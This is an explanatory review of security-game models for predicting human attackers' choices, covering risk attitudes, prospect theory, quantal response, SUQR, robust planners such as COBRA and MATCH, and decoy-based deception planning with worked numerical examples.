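# Predicting human attackers from their risk attitudes: models, deception and the evidence

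## Security games and the question of how an attacker chooses

A security game is a mathematical model of a contest between a defender who has too few guards and an attacker who can watch those guards before deciding where to strike. Researchers in artificial intelligence and game theory (the study of decisions whose outcome depends on what other people decide) use security games to plan patrols at airports, on flights and in ports, and to place decoys in computer networks. Every plan depends on a forecast of what the attacker will do. Many of these forecasts use models from economics and psychology, particularly models of how people handle risk, on the reasoning that an attacker who picks a target is taking a gamble much like any other.

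The field's standard example is Los Angeles International Airport, which has eight terminals and six inbound roads. Its police had too few dog units and officers to cover them all at once, as the computer scientist Milind Tambe explains in Airport Technology's *Game theory at Los Angeles Airport*. With three dog units, the police might search terminals 1, 3 and 6 one day and 2, 4 and 6 the next, but someone who watches for long enough can learn any fixed rotation. The police therefore wanted random schedules, which people are bad at producing by hand. Giving every terminal the same chance of being searched is not good enough either, because an attack on one may do far more harm than an attack on another. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes ARMOR, the program that Tambe's group built to produce the schedules. ARMOR, which the airport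 began using in August 2007, draws schedules at random, with weights that reflect what each target is worth to both sides.

### The game

ARMOR uses a Stackelberg security game, in which a defender first commits to a randomised protection plan and an attacker observes the plan before picking a target. The attacker knows the odds that each target is protected, but not where the guards will be on the day.

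A player can gain by announcing a plan to an enemy, as a small example shows. Suppose the leader can play a or b and the follower can play c or d. The payoffs, with the leader's first, are 2 and 1 for a with c, 4 and 0 for a with d, 1 and 0 for b with c, and 3 and 2 for b with d. If both move at once, the leader plays a because it gives the leader more whatever the follower does. The follower answers with c, and the leader gets 2. If the leader instead commits to tossing a fair coin between a and b, the follower earns an average of 0.5 from c and 1 from d, so the follower plays d and the leader gets an average of 3.5.

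With eight targets and three guards, there are 56 ways to place the guards, and a mixed strategy gives a probability to each. The coverage of each target matters to the attacker, meaning the probability that a guard protects it when the attack comes. The eight coverages add up to three, the number of guards.

Each target also carries four payoffs. The attacker gets a reward if the target is unguarded and a penalty if it is guarded, and the defender has a reward and a penalty the other way round. The two sides' payoffs need not mirror each other. A terrorist whom the police catch may still gain from the publicity, for instance. Expected utility is the average payoff of a choice, each outcome weighted by its probability. For the attacker it works out as

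expected utility = coverage × penalty + (1 − coverage) × reward

In *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013) show players a gate with a coverage of 0.59, a reward of 8 and a penalty of −3. The expected utility of attacking it is 0.59 × (−3) + 0.41 × 8, or about 1.5 points.

### The perfectly rational attacker

ARMOR and the systems that followed it assumed an attacker who always takes the target with the highest expected utility. Yang and colleagues call this a reasonable starting point for a first generation of systems. The assumption requires only the attackers' payoffs, not data on how they behave. It also keeps the computation manageable, because the attacker's reply to any plan is a single target, whereas realistic models of human choice tend to produce much harder optimisation problems. The assumption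 has some empirical support too. *Human Adversaries in Security Games* (Yang, 2014) cites research that found terrorists to be psychologically normal people who plan with care. The same research tradition finds that careful planners still fall short of the optimum, because they have limited information and memory and sometimes pursue several objectives at once.

*Robust solutions to Stackelberg games* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2010) tested how people play the attacker. It turned the airport problem into a game in which engineering students, paid 15 cents a point, tried to steal treasure from behind eight doors guarded by three pirates. In one version the students saw the exact coverage of every door. The table shows one of the four games, with the guards placed by DOBSS, the solver inside ARMOR. The attacker's averages are calculated from rounded coverage figures, so differences of 0.1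 between them are not meaningful.

| Door | Coverage | Attacker's reward / penalty | Attacker's average | Defender's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 / −2 | 1.0 | −5.00 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 9 / −4 | 1.5 | −0.97 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 5 / −3 | 1.4 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 6 / −3 | 1.4 | −1.38 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 7 / −3 | 1.4 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 / −2 | 1.0 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.61 | 10 / −4 | 1.5 | 0.39 |
| 8 | 0.27 | 3 / −3 | 1.4 | −4.57 |

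Six doors are practically tied for the attacker. The solver assumes the attacker breaks the tie in the defender's favour by choosing door 7, which gives the defender 0.39 points. In theory this assumption is harmless, because the defender can make door 7 strictly the best choice by shifting a tiny amount of coverage. But people do not notice such small differences. Only 12.5% of the players chose door 7, and the defender averaged −2.19 points.

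That figure is worse for the defender than chance. The defender would have lost about 1.5 points against a player who chose at random among all eight doors, and about 1.0 against one who chose at random among the six tied doors. The players must have favoured doors 1 and 8, which have little or no guard and where the defender loses most. Only forty people played this version, so this is just a hint that their departures from the optimum were systematic.

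Pita and colleagues had deliberately picked payoffs under which small departures hurt the defender, so the size of the loss does not show how much a typical site would lose. In another of their four games, players who saw the exact coverage did less damage to the DOBSS plan than to any rival plan in the first round of tests. The fourth game was zero-sum, meaning that whatever one side gains the other loses, so any departure from the attacker's best choice can only help the defender. An attacker's errors can hurt the defender only when the two sides value the targets differently.

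### What a risk attitude is

A person's risk attitude is the way their choices between uncertain options differ from always choosing the highest average payoff. *Robust Strategy against Unknown Risk-averse Attackers in Security Games* (Qian, Haskell and Tambe, 2015) gives an example with two targets. The first is guarded with probability 0.4 and gives the attacker 1 point if unguarded. The second is guarded with probability 0.6 and gives 2 points if unguarded. The attacker loses 1 point if caught at either. Both targets have an expected utility of 0.2, so an attacker who cares only about averages is indifferent between them.

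A risk-averse attacker takes the first target, because it offers a smaller prize with a better chance. Models usually capture this by making each extra point worth less than the one before. If the second point is worth only half as much as the first, the second target's value drops from 0.2 to zero. A risk-seeking attacker goes for the bigger prize. A defender who has planned on an attack on the second target can lose heavily if the attacker chooses the first. If the defender loses 10 points when an attack on the first target succeeds, the defender's average falls from 0.2 to −5.6, and the example puts no limit on that loss. Qian and colleagues point to studies that found risk aversion in Al Qaeda as an organisation. Those findings concern the planners, who have few resources to waste, not the people they send.

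Loss aversion is the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. Prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's descriptive theory of choice, typically gives losses a little more than twice the weight of gains. In the table above, multiplying the penalties by 2.25 lowers door 7's value from 1.5 to about −1.6. The best doors are then 1 and 6, which are unguarded and each pay 1 point for certain. If the attacker chooses door 1, the defender loses 5.

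Probability weighting is the curve that turns a stated probability into the weight it gets in a decision. Studies usually find an inverse-S curve, on which people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones, though some researchers report the reverse, an S-shaped curve. With the standard inverse-S curve that Yang and colleagues use, a probability of 0.6 counts as roughly 0.49 and one of 0.4 as roughly 0.38. With those weights, the attacker in Qian's example prefers the second target, the risky one, whereas loss aversion on its own favours the first. The parts of prospect theory can therefore favour different choices, so a study that finds the theory predicting well or badly does not show which part was responsible.

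Ambiguity aversion is the tendency to avoid options whose probabilities are unknown. A burglar may prefer a building known to be guarded on half of all nights to one about which nothing is known, even if the second would seem no more dangerous on reflection. Ambiguity aversion can't affect choices in an experiment that tells participants how likely each door is to be guarded, but it may matter a good deal to someone outside a real building.

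### Noise, information and goals

People also pass up the option with the highest average payoff for reasons that have nothing to do with risk. A player who does so may dislike gambling, or may have done the sums in a hurry and would choose differently on a second try. The second case is noise, which quantal response (QR) models by assuming that people choose better options more often but not always. Qian and colleagues argue that models that add noise are "orthogonal" to risk aversion. That is right for the noise itself, but one of the models they mean, subjective utility quantal response (SUQR), also estimates from the data how heavily the attacker weighs coverage, and an attacker's caution would show up in that weight.

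Limited information is another cause. Someone who has seen no patrols may assume that the guards spread themselves evenly, which gives every door a coverage of 0.375. Door 7 then looks worth 4.75 points, and choosing it is rational given that mistaken assumption. Pita and colleagues found that players who had seen nothing did behave much like this, and a plan that concentrated guards on the doors such players like best was the only one in the main experiment to earn the defender a positive average score. The defender's side can make errors too. *Risk-Averse Strategies for Security Games with Execution and Observational Uncertainty* treats both the attacker's faulty observations and guards who do not carry out the plan exactly. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) analyses an intrusion in which the players hold wrong models of the game itself.

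Finally, the attacker's goals may differ from those in the defender's model. ARMOR allows for several types of attacker, such as terrorists, smugglers and petty criminals, each with its own payoffs. A smuggler may ignore the most crowded terminal because crowds are irrelevant to smuggling, not because of an unusual attitude to risk. Qian's doctoral work treats uncertainty about the attacker's risk attitude and uncertainty about the attacker's payoffs as separate problems.

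The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If attackers choose noisily, the defender should make sure that no target nearly as attractive as their best option would be disastrous to lose. If they are risk-averse, the defender should move guards towards the small, safe targets that a plan based on average payoffs leaves unguarded. If the defender has the attacker's payoffs wrong, a better psychological model will not help much, and may do harm by treating the attacker's goals as quirks. Experimenters can partly separate these causes. Showing participants the exact coverage removes most of the information problem, paying them by the point fixes their goal (provided that 15 cents is enough to care about), and repeating a choice reveals the noise. A risk attitude is the consistent preference for safer or riskier targets that remains when the average payoffs are equal. Police and network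 defenders have none of these controls, so they see which target was attacked but must guess at the causes.

### Where AI comes in, and what to ask of a study

AI's oldest role in security games is planning. In ARMOR, for example, software computes the odds and draws the schedule. In experiments such as the eight-door game, a program plays the guards against people. AI is also used to model attackers. Yang's thesis includes a method that learns how poachers choose, using records of past crimes, most of which have no known offender. Attackers have recently begun to use AI themselves, and it is not obvious whose risk attitude a defender should model when they do. The older question of how human attackers choose also remains. *Beyond Best Response* (2026), a paper on planning deception, replaces the perfectly rational attacker with a quantal one in case the defender's model of the attacker is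 wrong.

For every study in this field, we can ask whether the model predicts what people choose and whether planning with it improves the defence. Yang and colleagues rightly measure the two separately, because the answers can differ. Pita and colleagues also tried a plan that uses no forecast and makes the worst door as harmless as possible. In the game shown above, it guaranteed the defender at least −1.63 whatever the player did, which is better than the −2.19 that the optimal plan earned. Planners call this a robust strategy because it limits the loss from an attacker's deviations without predicting them in detail. For zero-sum games, Qian and colleagues prove that the defender can leave the attacker's risk attitude out of a robust plan altogether. A good forecast might still win a few extra points in these games, but the defender does not need it for protection.

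## How the models turn risk attitudes into predicted attacks

Outside zero-sum games, a defender needs either a forecast of the attacker's choice or a plan that still works if the forecast is wrong. Most forecasts in this field score each target from its coverage, reward and penalty, then use a choice rule to turn the scores into a predicted attack. Risk attitudes affect the scores, and the choice rule adds noise. Many disagreements about the models come from whether a researcher changed the scoring or the choice rule.

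An attacker might face two targets. Target A has a coverage of 0.1, a reward of 6 and a penalty of −10. Target B has a coverage of 0.4, a reward of 7 and a penalty of −2. The expected utility of attacking A is 0.1 × (−10) + 0.9 × 6 = 4.4, and that of attacking B is 0.4 × (−2) + 0.6 × 7 = 3.4. An attacker who maximises expected utility always chooses A, but one who dreads losing 10 points might well prefer B.

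### Prospect theory

Prospect theory changes the score. It first replaces each payoff with a subjective value, measured from a reference point that security-game researchers usually set at zero:

value of a gain c = c^a

value of a loss c = −θ × c^b

The exponents a and b are normally below 1, so the tenth point matters less than the first. The number θ is loss aversion. The theory then replaces each probability p with a decision weight:

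weight of p = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

When γ is 1, the weight equals the probability, and lower values bend the curve into the inverse-S shape. A target's score, its "prospect", is the weight of being caught times the value of the penalty, plus the weight of getting away times the value of the reward.

The usual parameters are 0.88 for both exponents, 2.25 for θ and 0.64 for γ. The 0.88 and 2.25 are medians from Tversky and Kahneman (1992), who estimated the parameters for each of 25 graduate students choosing between gambles and sums of money. They estimated separate values of γ for gains (0.61) and losses (0.69), and Yang and colleagues use 0.64, a single value between the two.

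With the usual parameters, A's reward of 6 has a value of 4.84 and its penalty of −10 has a value of −17.07. The 0.1 chance of being caught gets a weight of 0.181 and the 0.9 chance of escape a weight of 0.737, so A scores about 0.48. B's reward has a value of 5.54 and a weight of 0.492, and its penalty has a value of −4.14 and a weight of 0.379, so B scores about 1.15. Prospect theory therefore predicts an attack on B. Using the separate curves for gains and losses changes the scores to 0.54 for A and 1.00 for B but does not change the prediction.

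Loss aversion alone does not explain the switch from A to B. If θ is 2.25 and everything else stays linear, A still scores higher, at 3.15 to B's 2.40. Probability weighting alone produces nearly a tie, with 2.62 for A and 2.68 for B. The two together give 0.36 for A and 1.74 for B. The prospect-theory attacker avoids A because a 10% chance of capture counts as 18%, and loss aversion then multiplies a penalty that was already large.

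Setting the reference point at zero also affects the predictions. An attacker who has already paid for tools and transport may regard going home with nothing as a loss, and the formula would then treat several outcomes differently. The security-game studies do not estimate the reference point from their data.

In its basic form, this model has no noise, so the attacker always chooses the target with the highest prospect. Yang and colleagues also tried a version in which the attacker may choose any target whose prospect is within a fixed margin of the highest.

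### Quantal response

Quantal response keeps expected utility as the score and changes the choice rule. The probability of attacking target i is

q(i) = e^(λ × U(i)) / sum over all targets k of e^(λ × U(k))

where U is expected utility and e is about 2.718. If λ is zero the attacker picks at random, and as λ grows the attacker comes ever closer to a perfect maximiser. Only the gaps between expected utilities matter. A mistake that costs little is common and a mistake that costs a lot is rare. The researchers apply the noise to the attacker only, because a computer plans for the defender.

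In the example the gap is one point. Yang and colleagues estimated a λ of 0.76 from the earlier eight-door experiment with students. With that value, the odds in favour of A are e^0.76, or about 2.1 to 1, so the model gives A a probability of 68%. With their estimate of 0.55 from online players, the probability is 63%.

No positive value of λ can put B ahead. Quantal response always ranks the targets in the same order as expected utility, and λ only changes how strongly people favor the higher-ranked ones, so the model cannot represent a person who consistently prefers the safer penalty.

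Yang and colleagues added one preference to the formula. In quantal response with rank-related expected utility (QRRU), the target with the least coverage gets a bonus:

q(i) is proportional to e^(λu × U(i)) × e^(λs × S(i))

Here S(i) is 1 for the least covered target and 0 for every other, and λs measures how strongly people favour that target. The idea comes from theories in which people pay special attention to extreme options, such as the one most likely to succeed. The estimates were 0.6 for λu and 0.77 for λs. A is the less covered target in the example, so it gets the bonus and its share rises to 80%. QRRU pushes the forecast towards A because its attacker is wary of guards, while prospect theory pushes it towards B because its attacker is wary of the size of the punishment.

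### Subjective utility quantal response

Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, kept the noisy choice rule and replaced the score. In SUQR the score is a weighted sum:

score = w1 × coverage + w2 × reward + w3 × penalty

Adding a probability to a payoff looks odd, because a reward should matter less when the chance of getting it is small. The researchers admit that this is unconventional, but suggest that people may use simple rules of thumb. They cite older findings in psychology that simple sums of a few features often predict well.

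Their weights were −9.85 for coverage, 0.37 for reward and 0.15 for penalty. A scores −0.985 + 2.22 − 1.5 = −0.265 and B scores −3.94 + 2.59 − 0.3 = −1.65. The gap of 1.385 gives A odds of about 4 to 1, or an 80% chance of being attacked, which matches QRRU's forecast.

SUQR has no explicit risk attitude, since it includes no value curve, loss aversion or probability weighting, but its weights can still imply a preference for safety. Under these weights, adding ten percentage points of coverage deters attackers as much as removing about 2.7 points of reward. For someone who goes by average payoff, the same ten points of coverage would offset only about 1.8 points of reward at a middling target with a reward of 5.5, a penalty of −5.5 and a coverage of 0.375. SUQR's attacker therefore avoids guards more than average payoffs justify. The same attacker responds less to penalties, because a penalty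 one point harsher offsets 0.4 points of reward under SUQR and 0.6 points for the person who goes by averages. Loss aversion would have made penalties matter more. Players may have looked at the guard percentages first and treated the penalty as a detail, which would reflect attention more than attitude to risk.

The fitted weights can also have the wrong sign. In *A Game of Thrones*, Kar, Fang and colleagues ran an online poaching game with nine rangers protecting 25 map cells. Players avoided the most heavily patrolled cells, but when the researchers fitted SUQR to the first round for one map, the weight on coverage was +2.876 and the weight on reward was −0.186. Those signs imply that poachers prefer cells with more rangers and fewer animals. Kar and colleagues also prove that if the coverage weight is positive, the best defence is a fixed patrol with no randomness, which would leave the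 same cells open to poachers every day.

They suspected that the fault lay in treating probability as linear, and they put the coverage through a curve that Richard Gonzalez and George Wu had proposed:

f(p) = δ × p^γ / (δ × p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

The score becomes w1 × f(coverage) + w2 × reward + w3 × penalty, where f is a curve with two parameters. The parameter δ sets the curve's elevation, meaning how large probabilities look overall, and γ sets its curvature. A γ below 1 gives the inverse-S shape usual in prospect theory, and a γ above 1 gives an S shape. With this curve, the coverage weight turned negative, as it should be. The fitted curves were S-shaped, which contradicts the usual form of prospect theory.

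One set of their estimates has a δ of 1.2 and a γ of 1.6. On that curve a coverage of 0.1 counts as 0.03, 0.4 counts as 0.39 and 0.7 counts as 0.82. Combining it with Nguyen's weights raises the forecast for A from 80% to 87%, because A's light guard now looks almost like no guard. (The curve and the weights come from different games, so the 87% shows only the direction of the effect.)

The first-round patrols may also have contributed to the wrong signs. They followed a maximin plan, which puts more rangers where there are more animals, so coverage and reward rose together across the map. This makes it hard to tell which of the two people were reacting to. The S-shaped curve may have helped partly because it reduced that correlation. If so, it is weaker evidence of how players perceive probability than it appears to be.

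### Fitting the parameters

Yang and colleagues used a grid search to fit prospect theory's four parameters. They recruited 80 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and had each of them choose one of eight gates to attack in each of 35 games. For any set of parameters, the model predicts one gate per game, so the researchers could count how many choices it predicted correctly. This count jumps when a predicted gate changes, so they couldn't use methods that need a smooth slope to follow. Instead, they tried 320,000 combinations of the parameters and kept the one with the highest count.

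The winning parameter set had exponents of 1.0 for gains and 0.6 for losses, θ = 2.2 and γ = 0.6. The exponent of 1.0 is at the edge of the allowed range. In the two-target example, these values give A a score of 2.57 and B a score of 2.05, so the predicted target changes back to A. This is mainly because the lower exponent for losses changes the value of a 10-point loss from −17.1 to −8.8.

The search barely improved the predictions. The usual parameters correctly predicted 25% of the gate choices in the fitting data, and the fitted parameters predicted 26%. In new games, both were right 29% of the time. Because two parameter sets can give different answers for a simple example and still predict equally well, the data don't determine the parameters, and the fitted values can't be treated as a measurement of the players' loss aversion.

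Models with a noisy choice rule allow a better method, maximum likelihood. The model assigns a probability to every choice that a player made. The researcher multiplies these probabilities together (or, in practice, adds their logarithms) and looks for the parameters that make the total as large as possible:

log-likelihood = sum over targets i of N(i) × log q(i)

N(i) is the number of players who attacked target i. For quantal response, QRRU and SUQR, this function is concave, so it has a single peak and standard software reliably finds the best answer.

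Even a reliable search gives an imprecise estimate when there are few choices to fit. Suppose ten people play the two-target game. If seven choose A, the best λ is 0.85. If six do, it is 0.41, and if eight do, it is 1.39. One person choosing differently therefore moves the estimate by at least 0.44, more than twice the gap between Yang and colleagues' two estimates of 0.55 and 0.76. Nguyen and colleagues estimated their three weights from 33 people who each played ten games, which is much better than ten choices but still a narrow base for describing attackers in general. Their five-weight version, which added the defender's own payoffs, fitted fewer new games than the three-weight version.

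Every model above assumes that the attacker reads the odds and payoffs directly. Learning models drop this assumption. Instance-based learning, for example, predicts choices from the outcomes an attacker remembers.

### Telling noise from risk attitude

The parameter λ measures how closely choices follow the scores. It is not a risk attitude, so a low λ does not mean that an attacker is bold or timid. The value of λ also depends on the payoff scale. If the experimenter multiplies every payoff in the example by ten but keeps the real rewards the same, a λ of 0.76 implies that more than 99.9% of players choose A. Matching the original behaviour would need a λ of 0.076.

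Even on a similar scale, λ does not seem to be a stable trait. Pita, John and colleagues, in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, re-estimated it separately for 15 sets of payoffs and got values from 0.01 to 1.39. Across those values, the predicted chance of an attack on A in the two-target game ranges from about 50% to 80%. They had picked the 15 from games in which a plan based on quantal response had done badly, so the spread may be wider than usual. A wrong λ also mattered more in some games than in others. In one game, lowering λ from 0.75 to 0.48 shifted only 7 percentage points of coverage in total across the eight gates. In another, lowering it to 0.43 shifted 40.

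SUQR multiplies the noise parameter λ by the weights, so doubling all the weights has the same effect as doubling λ. Nguyen and colleagues therefore set λ to 1, which doesn't limit what the model can predict. A weight of −9.85 on coverage could reflect either a strong fear of guards or a population that chooses very consistently. Only the ratios between the weights measure preferences separately from the noise.

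In principle, data from one game can distinguish noise from a systematic attitude. Quantal response never gives B a higher probability than A, so if most people choose B, something other than noise is influencing them. In a small sample, though, most people can choose B by chance. If ten people follow quantal response with a λ of 0.76, there is about a 6% chance that six or more of them choose B. An experimenter who runs many small games will see this regularly.

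Most people could also choose B without disliking risk. Attackers who have seen few patrols may lean towards assuming that guards are spread evenly, as players did in the eight-door game. Here, an even spread gives each target a coverage of 0.25. An attacker whose belief is halfway between the truth and the even spread thinks the coverage is 0.175 for A and 0.325 for B. The expected utilities are then 3.2 for A and 4.1 for B, so a risk-neutral attacker who always maximises expected utility attacks B. The same is true of any such attacker who leans more than about 27% of the way towards the even spread.

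Differences between people can also look like noise. Suppose that 68% of players choose A. Everyone may be a quantal responder with a λ of 0.76, or 68% may be perfect maximisers while the other 32% follow prospect theory, with no noise in either group. Both accounts fit this game, but they make different predictions when the coverage changes. If the guard's time shifts so that A has a coverage of 0.2 and B has 0.3, quantal response predicts that 24% will still attack A. The mixed account predicts that nobody will, because both groups now prefer B. An experimenter can tell these accounts apart by asking the same people to choose several times under different coverages, but not by asking each person to choose once.

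Similar confusions arise within prospect theory itself. Tversky and Kahneman called the estimation of so complex a model "problematic", because it is hard to separate a test of the theory from a test of the particular formulas. They noticed that people who were especially cautious about likely gains also tended to be less willing to gamble on unlikely ones, but could not tell whether this came from the height of the weighting curve or the bend of the value curve. Their participants' answers were also not very consistent. When the students valued six of the gambles again in a different session, the correlation between the two sets of answers averaged only 0.55, even though the experiment was designed to produce high-quality data and took three hours with each student. A defender who has a few dozen recorded attacks by unknown people is in a much weaker position to estimate the model.

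### Plans that need less of a forecast

A plan also depends on what the defender could lose. Suppose the defender in the example has one guard who works on half of all days, so the two coverages add up to 0.5. The defender loses 6 points if an attack on A succeeds, 4 if an attack on B succeeds, and nothing if the guard stops the attack.

DOBSS is the solver for attackers who always maximise expected utility. *Playing Games for Security* (Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues, 2008) explains that it searches for the defender's plan and the attacker's reply at the same time. A 0-or-1 variable marks the target the attacker chooses, and constraints force that target to have the attacker's highest expected utility. Among the pairs that satisfy the constraints, the solver picks the one best for the defender. Problems of this form, called mixed-integer linear programs, are hard in theory, but commercial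 software often solves them quickly. DOBSS was designed for defenders who may face several types of attacker. Three types with eight targets each would make 512 combined replies if the solver treated them as one opponent. DOBSS handles each type separately and needs only 24 of the 0-or-1 variables.

In the example, DOBSS raises A's coverage to 0.14, where both targets are worth 3.76 to the attacker. DOBSS assumes the attacker then breaks the tie in the defender's favour by choosing B.

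At the other extreme, maximin, the robust plan from the eight-door game, makes no forecast. With a coverage of 0.4 for A and 0.1 for B, the defender loses 3.6 points on average whichever target the attacker picks. But maximin ignores everything known about what attackers want, so it protects a tempting target no more carefully than one that no sensible attacker would choose.

COBRA, which Pita and colleagues introduced along with the eight-door experiment, lies between the two. It assumes that the attacker will choose some target within a margin ε of the best expected utility, and it plans for the worst choice inside that margin. A second parameter, α, accounts for the attacker's limited observation. The planner replaces the true probabilities with the ones the attacker is likely to believe, a weighted average that gives weight α to an even spread and 1 − α to the true probabilities. If both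 parameters are zero, COBRA gives the same plan as DOBSS. If ε is very large, every target falls inside the margin and the result is maximin. With α at zero and ε at 2.5, a value that Yang and colleagues often used, COBRA raises A's coverage to 0.24. At that point A is worth 2.5 points less than B to the attacker, so COBRA no longer plans for an attack on A.

COBRA's weakness is that it fully accounts for a target just inside the margin but ignores one just outside. In one game that Yang and colleagues tested, COBRA gave a gate a coverage of 0.05 or less because the attacker could win only 1 point there and might lose 10. About 10% of the players chose it anyway, and the defender lost 6 points each time an attack there succeeded.

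MATCH, the method that Pita, John and colleagues proposed, replaces the edge with a slope. The defender's loss from a departure by the attacker may be at most β times what the departure costs the attacker:

defender's loss ≤ β × attacker's loss

MATCH keeps the defender's loss small if the attacker gives up little by choosing A over B, and allows a larger loss if the attacker gives up a lot. With β at 1, it sets A's coverage to about 0.21, and the attacker and defender each lose 1.86 points on average if the attacker chooses A instead of B. When β is zero, MATCH offers the same guarantee as maximin, and when β is very large, it gives the same plan as DOBSS.

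COBRA and MATCH still make assumptions about people. Both need the attacker's payoffs, and both measure a departure from the best choice by how much expected utility the attacker gives up. MATCH therefore counts a risk-averse attacker's consistent sacrifice of several points for safety as a large mistake, and it allows large mistakes to hurt the defender more. The parameters also have to be set. Pita, John and colleagues left β at 1 throughout. Nguyen and colleagues later introduced a model of the attacker into MATCH, which was built to avoid one. They chose β by testing 100 values against simulated SUQR attackers, and in another variant they replaced expected utility with SUQR's score.

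### From forecast to plan

The table shows each approach's plan for the example. The last column gives the defender's average against a quantal attacker with a λ of 0.76, so it favours the plan built for that attacker. All averages use unrounded coverages.

| Approach | Coverage of A | Coverage of B | Average if A is attacked | Average if B is attacked | Average against the quantal attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
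| Prospect theory, usual parameters | 0.08 | 0.42 | −5.53 | −2.31 | −4.78 |
| DOBSS | 0.14 | 0.36 | −5.16 | −2.56 | −3.86 |
| MATCH, β = 1 | 0.21 | 0.29 | −4.71 | −2.86 | −3.22 |
| COBRA, α = 0, ε = 2.5 | 0.24 | 0.26 | −4.56 | −2.96 | −3.17 |
| Quantal response, λ = 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −4.51 | −2.99 | −3.17 |
| SUQR | 0.27 | 0.23 | −4.38 | −3.08 | −3.18 |
| Maximin | 0.40 | 0.10 | −3.60 | −3.60 | −3.60 |

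Prospect theory takes guards away from A, the target whose loss would hurt the defender more, because it assumes the 10-point penalty will keep people out. If the attacker is a perfect maximiser, they attack A and the defender loses 5.53. The noisy models and the two hedging methods produce nearly the same plan, even though they make different assumptions about the attacker. With other payoffs their plans can differ much more, but the example shows why a plan's success in the field may be weak evidence for the psychology behind it. The QR and COBRA plans differ by about one percentage point of coverage, and no realistic number of attacks would show which is based on the better account of human choice.

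Finding these plans is easy with two targets, because there is only one number to choose and a computer can try its possible values. With eight targets and three guards there are seven numbers to choose, and trying them in steps of 0.01 would mean up to about a hundred trillion combinations. The planner needs a faster method, and such methods work best when the problem is convex, because then a plan that no small change can improve is the best plan overall.

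Planning against a quantal attacker is not a convex problem. The defender's average is a ratio of sums of exponentials, and its slope can rise before it falls. In the example, raising A's coverage from 0 to 0.05 adds 0.57 points to the defender's average, and the next three steps of 0.05 add 0.72, 0.71 and 0.45. Raising it beyond 0.25 lowers the average because it exposes B. This example has only one peak, but with more targets there may be several, and a program that climbs the nearest one can miss the highest. Yang and colleagues therefore started the search from 300 random points and kept the best result, which makes a good plan likely but does not guarantee the best one.

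QRRU adds another complication because its bonus goes to whichever target has the least coverage. In the example, the defender's average jumps from −3.44 to −3.12 when A's coverage passes B's. The researchers handled this by solving the problem once for each target, assuming each time that it was the least covered, and then comparing the answers.

A prospect-theory attacker creates a different kind of jump, moving from A to B all at once when A's coverage reaches about 0.08. The yes-or-no variables of DOBSS can represent this switch, but the standard software needs straight lines and the weighting function is curved. Yang and colleagues replaced the curve with five straight pieces that stay within 0.03 of it. Kar and colleagues, whose score contains both a curve and noise, used PASAQ, an approximate solver.

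MATCH avoids most of this work because its constraints are all linear, so ordinary software can solve it. Pita, John and colleagues found that it ran orders of magnitude faster than the search against a quantal attacker in games with up to 50 targets. For an agency that often has to redraw its schedule, that speed may matter more than a slightly better forecast.

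## Decoys in theory and simulation

A guard can stop or deter an attack, but a decoy works only if the attacker makes a mistake. A honeypot computer, for example, protects nothing if no intruder mistakes it for a real one. It is therefore odd to plan a deception against the perfectly rational attacker assumed in early security games. *Beyond Best Response* calls this a basic mismatch between the assumption and the purpose of the game.

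The mismatch is only partial, because an attacker can make a mistake without reasoning badly. Suppose an attacker knows that one of five identical servers is fake but cannot tell which. A perfect reasoner may still find an attack worthwhile, and one attack in five will hit the fake. Much of the theory relies only on this kind of mistake. *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (2017) treats deception as a contest between rational agents. Yang and Zhu (2025), in *Bi-Level Game-Theoretic Planning of Cyber Deception for Cognitive Arbitrage*, plan against an intruder who revises beliefs correctly but does not know which deception technique is active. They add biases such as confirmation bias only in the simulated attack. Well-timed changes of technique raised the total reward by at least 40%, but Yang and Zhu doubt that decoys that look good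 in simulation work as well against people.

Other models add a different kind of mistake, in which the attacker knows the odds but misjudges them (prospect theory) or chooses carelessly (quantal response). Apart from one comparison on human data, the attackers in the work below are programs that follow a formula. The results show what a defender would gain if people followed the formula, not whether they do.

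### An attacker who misjudges rewards

*Reward-Based Deception with Cognitive Bias* (Wu, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2019) models an attacker's movement from place to place as a Markov decision process. The attacker chooses an action at each place, and chance determines where it leads. The defender divides a fixed budget, such as patrol hours, among the places. Each place then has a true reward for the attacker and a perceived one. The defender tries to divide the budget so that the moves that look good to a biased attacker bring little true reward, without using any fake assets.

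The attacker looks one step ahead and values each action as

perceived value = sum over places of weight(chance of arriving there) × perceived reward there

The weight follows prospect theory's inverse-S curve, and the perceived reward is the true reward raised to the power 0.88. The attacker picks each action with a probability proportional to its perceived value. The defender minimises the true reward that this attacker collects over a fixed number of steps, and limits the attacker's chance of reaching certain sensitive places. Because every reward is positive, loss aversion has no role in the model.

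In a small example, the attacker chooses between two actions. Action a has a true average reward of 2.3 and b has 2.5, but with a γ of 0.6 the attacker perceives them as 2.07 and 1.86. (The paper's text names a as the better action, but b is better by its own numbers.) An attacker who always took the best-looking action would choose a and earn 0.2 points less on average than with b.

However, the attacker in the model doesn't always take the best-looking action. It chooses actions in proportion to their perceived value, so it picks action a 53% of the time, compared with 48% for an attacker who saw the true rewards but chose by the same rule. The biased attacker averages 2.395 points, the unbiased one 2.404, and a perfect maximiser 2.5, so about nine-tenths of the biased attacker's shortfall comes from the proportional choice rule and only a tenth from prospect theory.

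The main simulation covers 35 street intersections in San Francisco. The reward at each one is the number of crimes recorded nearby in four weeks of October 2018, divided by the patrol hours assigned there. The planner has 400 hours to distribute against a criminal who makes 20 moves. One intersection with 48 recorded crimes received 106 hours. The criminal's chance of reaching any of three sensitive intersections was 19%, below the limit of 30%.

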